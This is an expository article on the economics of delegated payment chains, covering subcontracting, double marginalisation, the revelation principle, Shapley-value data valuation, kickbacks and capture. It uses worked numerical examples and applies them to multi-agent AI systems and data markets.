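# Delegated reward allocation: when agents pay their own subagents and data suppliers

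## How delegated payment works and what can go wrong

In delegated reward allocation, one party pays an agent for a result and leaves that agent to pay whoever helped produce it. Governments do this when they hire a prime contractor who then hires subcontractors. The same pattern appears in software. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes systems in which a supervising program splits a task among specialised programs and combines their results. In markets for training data, a buyer pays for a machine-learning model, and somebody has to divide the money among the people whose data went into it. Economists study such arrangements as principal-agent problems, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal does not.

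Suppose a top payer offers 100 for an answer to a hard question. A middle agent accepts, buys help from a subagent for 30 and data from a supplier for 20, and keeps 50. The top payer sees only its contract with the middle agent and the answer. The 30 and the 20 are delegated payments, which the middle agent sets and pays out of its own earnings.

Delegated payment gives the middle agent a reason to keep costs down. If it finds an equally good subagent for 25 instead of 30, it keeps the extra 5, so nobody has to order it to look. Unfortunately, it gains just as much if it saves the 5 by underpaying a subagent.

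Squeezing the subagent's pay can raise the real cost of the work. Suppose the middle agent can do the subagent's part itself at a cost of 40. The subagent's cost is either 10 or 30, with equal chances, and only the subagent knows which. An offer of 30 always succeeds. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time, and otherwise the middle agent does the work itself at 40, so its average outlay is 25. The middle agent therefore prefers to offer 10. But the real cost of the work averages 20 under the high offer and 25 under the low one, because half the time the middle agent spends 40 on work the subagent could have done for 30. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006), a survey of the theory, identifies this as the typical distortion, in which a prime contractor outsources too little and offers too low a price. The contractor also adds its own margin, so profit is lost at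 each link of a longer chain.

### Four design choices

How much harm this does depends on four choices in the design of the chain.

The top payer could set the split itself by writing three separate contracts and using the middle agent only as an adviser, or it could delegate the whole decision to one of the producers or to a manager who produces nothing. Mookherjee's survey compares all three arrangements. A producer who sets the split has a reason to keep work for itself. A manager who produces nothing lacks that incentive but still gains from every unit it does not pay out.

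When the middle agent pays helpers out of its own earnings, every unit it gives them is a unit it loses, so it has a motive to underpay them. Suppose instead that the top payer gives it 50 for its own work and a separate budget of 50 for helpers, and takes back anything unspent. The middle agent then has no motive to underpay helpers, but it also has no motive to be thrifty, since overpaying a friend costs it nothing. A subsidy lies between these two arrangements. Mookherjee explains that the top payer can correct the shortage of outsourcing by subsidising outsourced work, but the middle agent then gains by exaggerating how much it outsourced.

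The top payer may see only the answer, or it may also see who did which part or what the subagent received. The subsidy requires seeing at least one of the last two. Among AI agents, the obstacles to seeing them are partly technical. Rauba and colleagues point out that a subagent's context window (the limited text a model can take in at once) holds material its supervisor never sees, and that the supervisor usually does not see the subagent's reasoning either.

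The outcome also depends on whether the subagent can deal with the top payer directly. Suppose the top payer makes a standing offer of 25 for the subagent's part. A subagent with a cost of 10 will now refuse anything less from the middle agent. The middle agent's low-offer strategy now costs it 25 half the time and 40 the other half, or 32.5 on average, so offering 30 becomes the better choice. The work then goes to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, even if nobody ever takes up the standing offer. Under full delegation the subagent has no such alternative, which in Mookherjee's account gives the middle agent its power over the price.

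### Hidden cost, hidden effort and the rents they create

The subagent in this example knows its cost before signing and the buyer does not, a problem economists call adverse selection. Under the offer of 30, a subagent with a cost of 10 earns a surplus of 20, called an information rent, only because the buyer cannot tell it apart from a subagent with a cost of 30. For larger orders, the rent equals the difference in unit cost times the quantity the buyer would order from the high-cost subagent.

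Buyers will give up some worthwhile trade to reduce how much they overpay low-cost sellers. *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) studies a buyer facing a seller whose unit cost is private. A low-cost seller gains by reporting high costs, so the buyer orders less from sellers who report them. The middle agent does a cruder version of this when it offers 10, giving up trade with the expensive subagent to avoid overpaying the cheap one.

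Hidden effort, or moral hazard, arises after signing. Say the subagent's part is now a task that can fail. Careful work costs the subagent 10 and succeeds two times in three; careless work costs nothing and succeeds one time in three. The middle agent sees only success or failure, so it must pay a bonus $b$ for success large enough that

$$\tfrac{2}{3}b - 10 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{3}b,$$

which means at least 30. On average the bonus costs 20, to buy effort that costs 10.

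If the subagent had money of its own, the middle agent could pay it 20 for success and charge it 10 for failure. The gap between the two outcomes would still be 30, but the average cost would fall to 10. Limited liability rules this out because the subagent can't be made to pay, as with a freelancer without savings or a program with no account of its own. The least it can receive is nothing. The extra 10 that the middle agent pays on average is called a liability rent. In the model of Martimort and colleagues, where the seller chooses a probability of success $e$ at a cost $\psi(e)$, the rent is $e\psi'(e)-\psi(e)$.

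Martimort and colleagues show that limited liability links the two problems, even when effort has no effect on unit cost. The seller's information rent must be at least as large as its liability rent, and only the most efficient sellers earn enough information rent for the buyer to handle the problems separately.

Whether the middle agent pays the bonus depends on its own contract. If it receives 100 only when the subagent's part succeeds, an extra one-third chance of success is worth about 33 to it, so it gains by paying a bonus that costs 20 on average. If success brings it only 50, the extra chance is worth about 17, and it does better to pay no bonus and accept careless work. If the top payer cannot tell a good answer from a bad one and pays regardless, the middle agent gains nothing from paying the bonus. Rauba and colleagues use the same odds in an example without an intermediary, in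 which an employer cannot see a miner's effort. On a fixed wage the miner shirks and the employer expects a profit of 1,000, while a bonus of 100 for finding gold raises that to about 1,433. With an intermediary between them, someone would have to give the intermediary a large enough stake in the gold to make paying the bonus worthwhile.

### Truthfulness and the revelation principle

A scheme is truthful when each agent does best by reporting its real costs, data, effort or identity. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes a stronger and a weaker version of this property.

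Dominant-strategy truthfulness means that honesty is each participant's best strategy whatever the others do. Suppose two subagents compete for the job, each with a cost between 0 and 40. The lower bidder wins and is paid the amount its rival bid. A subagent's own bid therefore affects whether it wins, but not how much it is paid if it wins. Bidding above its cost risks losing a profitable job, and bidding below its cost risks winning at a loss, so it should bid its true cost and doesn't need to know anything about its rival.

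Bayesian truthfulness is weaker because it makes honesty best only on average, and only if the others are honest too. Suppose the lower report still wins, but the winner receives the midpoint between its own report and 40. If its rival is honest, a subagent with a cost of 10 that reports 10 wins three times in four and gains 15 each time it wins, for an average of 11.25. If it reports 20, it gains 20 when it wins but wins only half the time, for an average of 10. No other report gives a higher average than the honest one. But if the subagent learns that its rival always reports 40, it should report just under 40 and gain almost 30.

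The reason to settle for the weaker, Bayesian kind is largely that the best-known dominant-strategy schemes, due to Clarke and Groves, generally don't balance the budget, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, and returning any surplus to the participants destroys the incentive to be honest. That matters in a chain of payments, where the middle agent has only 100 to divide. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found a Bayesian scheme that does balance, but some agents would rather not take part once they know their own costs or tastes.

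By the revelation principle, any outcome that agents reach in equilibrium under any set of rules, even if they pad and bluff, is also the outcome of a scheme that asks them to report what they know and in which they do best by reporting it truthfully. For example, in an ordinary auction that pays the winner its own bid, a subagent with a cost of 10 would bid 25. The midpoint rule builds this padding into the payment, so the subagent gains nothing by padding its report as well. The general proof works the same way. If an agent with cost $t$ sent the message $m(t)$ under the old rules, the new scheme asks for its cost and applies $m$ itself. If the agent could gain by reporting $t'$ instead, it could also have gained by sending $m(t')$ under the old rules, so the old behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

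Mookherjee concludes that a central organisation, in which everyone reports to the top payer and waits for instructions, can reproduce the outcome of any delegated chain with the same members. Delegated payment can therefore at best match central control.

That conclusion holds only under the principle's assumptions, which are strong:

- Communication is free, and so are processing the reports and writing the contracts. If the subagent's knowledge does not fit into a report, a middle agent close to the work may decide better than the top payer could.
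- Agents do not collude. The two bidders above could agree that one will bid 40, so that the other collects 40 and shares it.
- The top payer can commit. If it cuts the price as soon as it learns that the true cost is 10, the next subagent will not admit to 10.

Even when all of this holds, the principle guarantees only that a good honest equilibrium exists. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that the same rules may also have worse equilibria, and that participants might end up in one of them.

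### Subcontract payments, side payments, kickbacks and capture

Most payments between agents are innocent. An ordinary subcontract payment is one that the top payer's contract foresees, such as the 30 for the subagent's help. In a borderline case, a middle agent pays 30 to a "subagent" that is really itself under another name. This looks like a subcontract, but the subagent is a false identity, or Sybil, which is an extra account that one agent runs to collect payments as if it were several agents.

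A side payment is any transfer between agents that the top payer's contract does not prescribe. If the subagent pays the data supplier 3 to deliver a day early, that is a side payment, and the top payer probably benefits. A tip of 5 from the middle agent to the subagent is harder to classify, because a contract that leaves all amounts to the middle agent arguably covers it.

A kickback is a hidden side payment from a payee back to the agent that chose, paid or assessed it, in return for favourable treatment. The harm depends on whose money is being spent. Suppose the subagent charges 40 and secretly hands back 10. If the 40 came out of the middle agent's own earnings, the middle agent has simply paid a price of 30. If the top payer reimburses the 40, it has lost 10. Mookherjee mentions a similar fraud under an outsourcing subsidy, in which the prime contractor claims to have outsourced more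 than it did and the subcontractor pays it for the favour. The kickback chapter in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* bans giving and taking kickbacks on federal contracts. It also forbids contractors at any level to pass a kickback on by including it in the price they charge the level above. Its definition of a kickback includes gifts, credits and any "thing of value", and does not require secrecy. The chapter also covers contractors' employees, who spend their employer's money.

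A loyalty discount is the borderline case. Ten per cent off the invoice lowers the cost that the top payer reimburses, but the same amount paid privately to the middle agent afterwards is a kickback.

Capture is a condition in which the power to allocate reward has come to serve the allocator or its allies instead of the top payer's purpose. The word comes from the study of regulators. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition by Carpenter and Moss, under which regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" towards the regulated industry, through that industry's own intent and action. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviews models that treat the problem as a three-tier hierarchy with unequal information, the same structure as a delegated payment chain. A middle agent that sends every data order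 to a supplier it partly owns, whatever the quality, has captured the budget. But an outsider may see the same pattern of orders if the agent keeps using one familiar supplier because it trusts the data. Repeated orders are therefore not enough to show capture, and Carpenter and Moss are right to require intent as well, although intent is the hardest part to establish.

### The Shapley value as a measure of fair shares

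To say that a middle agent underpays someone, one needs an idea of what that someone should get. The usual candidate is the Shapley value, which gives each party its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. For a set $N$ of $n$ parties, where $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ can earn by itself, party $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

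The bracket is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The weights make every group size count equally, and every group within a size.

Take a builder who can make a product worth 90 if it has data from A or from B, who hold identical data. The builder alone earns nothing, and neither do A and B without the builder. There are six possible orders of joining:

| Order of joining | Builder adds | A adds | B adds |
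|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, A, B | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Builder, B, A | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| A, builder, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, builder | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, builder, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, builder | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 15 | 15 |

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, worked out the same case with one trader who has a left glove and two who each have a right glove. If only pairs sell, the left-glove trader gets two-thirds of the proceeds and each right-glove trader gets one-sixth. He contrasted this with pure competition, where the price of right gloves falls to zero. A middle agent that keeps whatever it doesn't pay out would push towards the competitive result by getting A and B to undercut each other until both sell for next to nothing. Whether that is underpayment or ordinary bargaining depends on which standard one accepts.

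With A as the only supplier, the builder and A would get 45 each. When B arrives, A loses 30, of which 15 goes to the builder and 15 to B, although the product is no better. Suppliers of copied data exploit this feature. A could also pay B 20 to stay away, collect 45, and keep 25, which would leave both suppliers better off than with 15 each. Shapley noted that the crowded side of a market may gain if some of its members withdraw, with or without compensation.

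In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) applied the formula to data markets. In one version, the analyst who builds the model is a player alongside the data sellers, as the builder is here. They favour the formula because it is the only rule that distributes the whole gain, pays equal contributors equally and useless ones nothing, and gives shares that add up when one dataset serves several uses. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) applies it to owners of whole datasets and studies how one owner's share changes as the number of other owners grows.

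None of these properties guarantees that the values $v(S)$ are reported truthfully. The formula takes $v(S)$ as known for every group, which for $n$ parties means on the order of $2^n$ values, and in machine learning each may require training a model. In a delegated chain, the builder is likely to produce these values, and it has its own claim on the 90.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

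A theorem about payment chains holds for every cost and strategy its model allows, provided its assumptions are true. It cannot show that real agents are unable to collude or that a real top payer will keep its promises. Simulations, including those with learning programs and language models, show how particular agents behave under particular rules, sometimes with tricks that the theoretical models leave out. The results may change with the training method or the prompt.

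Experiments can test whether people keep whatever they don't pay out when they are free to do so. Researchers can hold the rules fixed and use random assignment to separate cause from coincidence, but the stakes are usually small and the relationships short. Records of schemes in use cover real stakes and long relationships, but they are a poor guide to how common kickbacks are. Successful kickbacks aren't recorded, so a rise in recorded cases may mean more corruption or only better auditing.

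## Theory: when paying through a middle agent costs the top payer nothing

Suppose an item is worth 1 to the top payer, and its maker's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the maker knows the cost. If the top payer offers to buy directly at a price $p$, the maker accepts whenever its cost is below $p$, which happens with probability $p$. The top payer's expected gain is therefore $p(1-p)$, which is highest at a price of 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

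Now let the top payer buy through a middle agent that cannot pay anything in and knows no more about the cost than the top payer does. The top payer promises it $P$ on delivery. The middle agent offers the maker $p$ and keeps the difference, so it expects $p(P-p)$ and does best with $p=P/2$. The maker then accepts with probability $P/2$, and the top payer expects

$$(1-P)\cdot\frac{P}{2}.$$

The top payer's expected payoff is largest when $P$ is 1/2. The middle agent then offers the maker 1/4, the maker accepts one time in four, and the expected payoff is 1/8. With two middle agents, the top payer still promises 1/2, but the first agent offers the second 1/4, the second offers the maker 1/8, and the top payer's expected payoff falls to 1/16. Each additional middle agent halves the top payer's expected payoff.

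Economists call this double marginalisation. Each party in the chain takes a margin and ignores what the others lose when that margin prevents trades. When the first middle agent enters, the top payer and the maker together lose 7/32 and the middle agent gains only 2/32, so 5/32 goes to no one.

The top payer recovers its whole loss if the middle agent can pay upfront. The middle agent buys the project for a fee and collects the full 1 on delivery. It then faces the top payer's original problem, so it offers the maker 1/2 and expects to make 1/4 before the fee. It will therefore pay a fee of up to 1/4, which is what the top payer expected to make by buying directly. At a fee of 1/4, the middle agent gains 1/4 if the maker accepts and loses 1/4 if the maker refuses.

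Even a partial fee helps the top payer. A middle agent with savings of 1/16 can pay all of it for the right to collect 1/2 on delivery, because it expects to earn 1/16 from the deal before the fee. This raises the top payer's expected gain from 1/8 to 3/16.

### The three conditions

The middle agent in this example makes nothing itself. A prime contractor often can, and then the top payer also has to discourage it from keeping too much of the work. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, showed that delegation can match the best central contract even so. As Mookherjee states the result, it needs three conditions:

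- The top payer can observe what the subcontract cost or how much of the work the middle agent did itself.
- The middle agent signs with the top payer before it talks to the subagent.
- The middle agent is indifferent to risk and has no limited liability.

Suppose the top payer must have a job done, and either a prime contractor or a subcontractor could do it. Their costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the top payer deals with both directly, it can hold an auction in which the lower bidder wins and is paid the other's bid. It then pays 2/3 on average, and no other scheme is cheaper.

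Suppose the top payer instead pays the prime contractor a flat price and observes only that someone did the job. A prime contractor with cost $c$ that offers the subcontractor $p$ expects to spend $p^2+(1-p)c$, which is lowest when $p=c/2$. If its own cost is 0.6, it offers 0.3, so it keeps the job even when the subcontractor could do it for between 0.3 and 0.6. The flat price has to cover the expected outlay of a prime contractor with the highest possible cost, which is 3/4, so delegation raises the top payer's bill from 0.667 to 0.75.

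The top payer can remove the excess by paying a fixed 1/2 and refunding half of whatever the prime contractor pays the subcontractor. The refund halves the prime contractor's cost of outsourcing, so its expected cost is $\tfrac12p^2+(1-p)c$, which it minimises by offering $p=c$, its own cost of doing the job. The job then goes to whoever can do it more cheaply. The refund averages 1/6, which brings the top payer's expected total back to 2/3.

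The general formula appears in Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. The top payer covers the subcontract bill $t_2$ and pays the prime contractor

$$t_1=\gamma\,(B-t_2)+\beta,\qquad \gamma=\left[1+\frac{F(c)}{c\,f(c)}\right]^{-1},$$

where $B$ is the value delivered, $\beta$ is a salary, and $F$ and $f$ are the distribution and density of the prime contractor's cost. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, $\gamma$ is 1/2 for every prime contractor. With other distributions it varies with the cost, and the prime contractor chooses from a menu of salaries and shares. A tax on the work it does itself, at a rate of $F(c)/f(c)$ per unit, has the same effect, and the top payer then needs to observe who did the work instead of what the subcontract cost.

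The prime contractor's share of the profit is below 1, whereas buying the project outright would give it all of the profit. Selling the project worked in the opening example because the middle agent had no private information when it signed. A prime contractor already knows its own cost when it signs, and sharing the profit limits the rent it can earn from that knowledge.

### What goes wrong without them

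If the top payer cannot observe the subcontract or the division of work, the prime contractor outsources too little, as just described. The exception is a job that needs fixed amounts from both producers, because the prime contractor then cannot replace the subcontractor's work with its own. But a different distortion appears, because the prime contractor regards its own rent as income while the top payer regards it as a cost. Suppose the prime contractor's cost is 0.3 and the subcontractor's is 0.2, again drawn from an even spread. Allowing for rents doubles each figure, so the top payer wants the work to go ahead only if it is worth at least 1. The prime contractor doubles only the subcontractor's cost, so it wants the work to go ahead if it is worth at least 0.7. Mookherjee offers this as one explanation of why managers build empires.

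The top payer earns less if the middle agent can get the maker's answer before signing, even when the middle agent is rich. In the earlier example, where the project is sold for a fee of 1/4, the middle agent would then sign only if the maker had agreed. It would never risk the fee, so the arrangement would amount to a plain price of 3/4 on delivery. The middle agent would offer the maker half of that, and the top payer would gain 1/4 with probability 3/8, or about 0.09 on average. With this order of signing, no combination of fee and price brings the top payer more than 1/8 on average, the same limit as with a middle agent that has no money. In effect, the middle agent earns a rent on what it has learned about the maker.

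The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. Under the half-refund contract, a prime contractor with a cost of 0.9 offers the subcontractor 0.9. The subcontractor accepts nine times in ten, and the prime contractor gains 0.05. The tenth time, the prime contractor must do the job itself at a cost of 0.9 for a payment of 0.5, losing 0.4. On average it breaks even or does slightly better, but only if it can cover that loss. A cautious prime contractor would want extra pay for the risk, and one with limited liability could not sign the contract.

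*Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1995) builds a theory of the limits to firms on this problem. In their theory, the cost of private information grows with the distance between the person who has it and the person who decides. A hierarchy needs rents to function, so a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry. In the opening example, five middle agents without savings would leave the top payer less than 0.01. Mookherjee therefore doubts that the no-loss result describes salaried managers. He thinks that if it applies anywhere, it applies to supply chains of large corporations with ample capital, as in defence or health care.

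### Chains of any length

A long chain of middle agents need not cost the top payer anything if every link meets the conditions. For example, if the first of two middle agents buys the project for 1/4 and resells it to the second on the same terms, the first breaks even, the second offers the maker 1/2, and the top payer still collects 1/4.

Mookherjee and Reichelstein (2001), in *Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies*, proved a general version for organisations with several layers and branches. Contracts first flow down from the top, and each manager chooses a profit target for its own department. Each manager then combines the cost reports from below with its own cost and sends a single figure to its superior. After receiving these reports, the top payer sets total output and sends output targets down, and each manager divides its target among the units below.

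Suppose a product needs one part from each of two teams. The teams report costs of 3 and 5, and the manager adds its own cost of 2. Leaving rents aside, the manager reports a total of 10, which is all its superior needs to know about the department.

Each department is a profit centre: its manager's pay rises linearly with the department's revenue minus what it pays to the units below. The departments don't sell on a market, so the scheme imputes their revenue by valuing each department's output at what the manager one level up would be willing to pay for it, which is the principle behind the Clarke and Groves schemes. Although output targets and payments depend on the reports of other branches, Mookherjee and Reichelstein show that each manager's best strategy does not depend on what those branches do.

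Delegation costs the top payer nothing only if the production process fits the organisation chart. A single cost figure can summarise a department only if the department's unit cost doesn't change with volume and its work separates cleanly from that of other departments. Every manager must also be able to absorb losses. When these conditions hold, the shape of the hierarchy doesn't affect incentives, so the top payer can choose a shape that spreads out the work of handling information. According to Mookherjee, this favours a hierarchy between a flat organisation and a single vertical chain.

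### When delegation beats central control

So far delegation has at best matched central control, as the revelation principle requires. But the principle assumes unlimited communication, and delegation can do better when communication is limited. *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1997) treats a contract as a list of "if … then" clauses and limits the number of clauses.

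They illustrate the effect with two competing suppliers. The numbers here are for the job in the earlier example, except that the prime contractor can report only whether its cost is "low" (below 1/2) or "high". Under central control, the top payer then offers the subcontractor 1/4 if the report is "low" or 3/4 if it is "high", and the prime contractor does the job if the subcontractor refuses. The ideal offer would equal the prime contractor's exact cost, which the top payer doesn't know.

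Under delegation, the prime contractor makes the same report and pays a tax of 1/4 or 3/4 if it does the job itself. It then offers the subcontractor half the sum of its cost and the tax. With a cost of 0.4, it offers 0.325, compared with a central offer of 0.25 and an ideal offer of 0.4. Delegation halves the error at every cost, and because the loss grows with the square of the error, it cuts the loss to a quarter.

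| Who deals with the subcontractor | What the top payer learns | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Top payer | Exact costs | 0.667 |
| Prime contractor | The subcontract bill | 0.667 |
| Prime contractor | "Low" or "high", and who did the job | 0.672 |
| Top payer | "Low" or "high" | 0.688 |
| Prime contractor | Only that someone did the job | 0.750 |

Melumad and colleagues prove that this ranking holds for any limit on the number of clauses, provided the top payer observes who did what and the other conditions hold. If the top payer observes only the joint output, the ranking can reverse, as the last row shows. They compare delegation with a central scheme in which each agent reports once, so a central scheme with several rounds of questions might do better. The number of clauses is also a rough measure of complexity, because a formula such as "refund half the subcontract bill" covers many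 contingencies in one line. The argument for delegation is therefore strongest where no such formula would work.

Delegation can also help when the top payer and an agent cannot commit to leaving their contract unchanged. Under central control, an agent's report reveals its cost before production starts, and both sides may then want to rewrite the contract. An agent that expects this will report differently. If the agent chooses the output itself, only the payment is left to renegotiate, and any change to it would help one side at the other's expense. Mookherjee credits this argument to Beaudry and Poitevin, but he doubts the broader claim that delegation solves commitment problems, because a top payer that cannot keep a promise about prices may not keep a promise to stay out of decisions either. *Organizational Structures and Manipulable Aggregate Information* adds that a central top payer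 may be tempted to misstate its agents' combined reports.

*Hierarchic contracting* (Sanchez and Hortala-Vallve, 2005) finds that delegation earns the top payer more than direct contracts when the agents' effort is hidden, rather than their costs. Two risk-averse agents produce something together, and contracts can depend only on the joint output, so each agent's effort raises the other's pay. An agent hired directly ignores this effect, but an agent that hires the other takes it into account, because a subagent that expects high output will accept a lower salary. At a level of risk where direct contracts earn half the ideal profit, the hierarchy earns about 69 per cent of it, according to the paper's formulas.

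This result is fragile because it depends on the middle agent being able to commit to working hard. The subagent accepts the lower salary because it expects that hard work, but at that level of risk the middle agent keeps only a third of the performance pay and passes on the rest. If it could slacken after signing, it would put in only the effort that its third justified, and the top payer could have set the same two shares directly.

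### One middle agent over several suppliers

A manufacturer that needs parts from two suppliers can contract with both. It can also let one supplier buy from the other, or put a manager who makes nothing over the two. Suppose the finished product is worth 1 and each supplier's cost again lies anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager knows both costs and pays each supplier exactly its cost. The manufacturer's best expected profit is then:

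| Who contracts with the suppliers | Product needs both parts | Product needs either part |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer contracts with each | 0.042 | 0.417 |
| One supplier buys from the other, for a flat price | 0.037 | 0.316 |
| Manager who knows both costs | 0.074 | 0.385 |

When the product needs both parts, the manufacturer gains because the manager in effect merges the suppliers into one firm. A supplier that asks for more makes the deal less likely, which hurts the other supplier. A merged firm bears that harm itself, so it asks for less than separate suppliers, which ignore it. When either part will do, a merger ends the competition that keeps prices down, because a separate supplier that asks for more loses the job to its rival.

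The general theorem, which Mookherjee draws from several papers, has the same pattern but needs narrow assumptions. For complementary parts, the proof assumes that costs follow an exponential distribution starting at zero. The manager must also know the suppliers' costs. If the manager has to discover them by making offers, double marginalisation returns.

In both columns, the manufacturer does worst when it leaves the buying to one of the suppliers. Mookherjee suggests this ranking may explain a pattern that the business historian Alfred Chandler observed, in which owners mostly delegate to managers who do no production work. The poor result is partly due to the flat price. A manufacturer that could see the subcontract and impose the right tax would do as well as if it contracted with both suppliers itself.

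### Controlling which offers the middle agent may make

A top payer may be able to dictate the offers a subagent receives without communicating with it directly. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) models this as a set of menus that the top payer permits. The middle agent, knowing its private information, picks one menu from the set, and the subagent chooses an item from it or declines them all.

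Their main theorem shows that a top payer who works through a middle agent can achieve any outcome that a central scheme could, so long as the subagent would report truthfully and take part even after learning what the middle agent knows. This means the subagent's truthfulness must be dominant-strategy, while the weaker Bayesian condition is enough for the middle agent. The subagent needs the stronger condition because the choice of menu may reveal the middle agent's information, and an incentive that works only on average may then fail. The loss from delegation is therefore exactly what the top payer gives up by requiring dominant-strategy rather than Bayesian truthfulness from the subagent.

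In many buying problems that gap is zero. Melumad and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that, in their setting, the top payer can replace the best Bayesian scheme with a dominant-strategy one at the same expected profit. But a gap appears when the participants' payments have to balance. Suppose two partners own an asset and one must buy the other out. If their shares are similar enough, a central scheme can always give the asset to the partner who values it more. Thereze and Vaidya show that a scheme in which one partner makes the offers cannot guarantee this under any split of ownership.

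They also study a purchasing division that knows how much its organisation needs a product but cares too little about the price. The best rule gives the division complete freedom up to a cap. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation can simply publish a maximum price for each quantity and allow any offer below it.

The middle agent can also do without savings if the top payer controls which offers it makes. In the opening example, the top payer could allow only an offer of 1/2 to the maker and fund it in full. It would then expect 1/4 even if the middle agent had no money. But the middle agent would earn nothing and have no reason to look for a cheaper maker. The model also assumes that the top payer can observe and enforce the terms offered to the subagent, which rules out secret refunds between the subagent and the middle agent.

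### Sharing the reward with a platform

Crowdsourcing platforms usually reveal little about how they choose and pay workers, so *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies an employer that observes only the result of a task and pays the platform based on that result. The platform then runs whatever auction among the workers earns it the most.

These contracts can be complicated, with a different payment for every level of quality. The paper proves that a fixed percentage of the reward is enough when every worker would produce the same spread of results, even if their costs differ. The employer then cares only whether the platform hires someone, not which worker it hires. The platform's hiring depends only on the average payment it expects, and a percentage can match any such average. If some workers do better work than others, the employer also needs to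 influence whom the platform picks, and a fixed percentage may not be the best way to do that.

In their example, success is worth 4 to the employer and happens half the time. Two workers have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the platform receives a share $\alpha$, it hires the cheaper worker as long as that worker's cost is below $\alpha$, and the employer expects

$$2(1-\alpha)\bigl(1-(1-\alpha)^2\bigr).$$

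The best share is about 42 per cent, which leaves the employer 0.77. An equal split leaves it 0.75, so that rule of thumb loses little. Hiring directly would bring the employer 1.33, so the platform's margin costs it about 0.56. A risk-neutral platform with enough capital could pay 1.33 for the whole reward and break even on average, so the employer loses here for the same reason as in the opening example.

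Having more workers can shrink the employer's loss from hiring through a platform. Bai and colleagues assume that all workers have the same chance of success and the same cost distribution. If that distribution has a monotone hazard rate, a standard condition, an employer that hires directly earns at most about three times what it earns through the platform, and this ratio falls to 1 as the number of workers grows. Without the condition, the loss can be much greater, and with no restriction on costs it has no upper limit.

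### Supply chains and shops

In retail, money flows the opposite way, from the customer up to the manufacturer, but the margins multiply in the same way. If a product costs 0.2 to make and customers value it at anything from 0 to 1, a manufacturer that owned the shop would charge 0.6 and earn 0.16 per potential customer. If the shop has a separate owner and pays a plain wholesale price, the manufacturer charges the shop 0.6 and the shop charges customers 0.8. The manufacturer then earns 0.08 per potential customer and the shop earns 0.04.

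A revenue-sharing contract can fix this. If the shop keeps a quarter of its revenue and pays a wholesale price of 0.05, a quarter of the production cost, it earns a quarter of the joint profit whatever price it charges, so it chooses 0.6. The shop still earns 0.04, while the manufacturer's profit rises to 0.12.

Like the profit centre, the contract shares revenue and cost at the same rate and depends on what the manufacturer can observe. A shop that under-reports its sales keeps more than a quarter of the revenue. The shop also bears in full any cost the contract leaves out. If it pays for all its advertising but keeps only a quarter of the resulting revenue, it will advertise too little.

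Thereze and Vaidya propose a different remedy for a dealer that can either resell a product or keep it for its own use. The seller ties the resale price to the wholesale price and promises to buy back goods the dealer doesn't want. The price rule leads the dealer to resell the product when the customer values it more. The buyback encourages a dealer with little use for the product to stock it anyway, and removes much of the risk that the dealer would otherwise need savings to bear. In their model, the seller earns as much as it would from the best auction between the dealer and the customer. Compared with leaving the dealer alone, the seller and the customer gain and the dealer loses.

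Examples from real supply chains show that observation matters. Mookherjee describes a study by Arruñada, Garicano and Vázquez of contracts between car manufacturers and dealers in Spain. The dealers decide on prices, advertising and after-sales service. Manufacturers keep the right to inspect the dealers' staff and machinery and measure sales against targets, and most can also audit the accounts. Some makers of packaged consumer goods set up audit departments to check retailers' purchases for breaches of contract, because retailers were stocking up heavily during promotions.

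These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because nobody compared the same chain with and without inspection. They suggest that incentives are only part of the explanation. Even the most reputable car manufacturers leave pricing and service to their dealers. Mookherjee attributes this to dealers knowing more about local conditions than they can report in time.

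## Theory: kickbacks and capture inside the chain

Refunding part of the subcontract bill stops a prime contractor from outsourcing too little, but it also gives both contractors a reason to inflate the bill. Suppose the top payer refunds 60 per cent of whatever the middle agent reports paying a subagent. The subagent would do the work for its true cost of 40, but it invoices the middle agent for 70 and secretly returns 30.

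| | Honest invoice | Padded invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Middle agent pays the subagent | 40 | 70 |
| Top payer refunds | 24 | 42 |
| Subagent secretly returns | 0 | 30 |
| Middle agent's net cost | 16 | −2 |
| Subagent's profit | 0 | 0 |

The pair gains 18, or 60 per cent of the 30 they added to the bill, and the top payer loses the same amount. Hiring help now earns the middle agent 2 instead of costing it 16. The subagent can also keep a share by returning only 21, which leaves each of them 9 better off.

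A lower refund rate weakens the motive to pad but doesn't remove it. At 20 per cent, the pair would still gain 6 from the same padding, and they could pad more. A cap on the invoice is more effective: with a cap of 45, they can gain at most 3. But a top payer needs to know roughly what the work costs to set a tight cap, and it bases the refund on reported cost because it lacks that knowledge.

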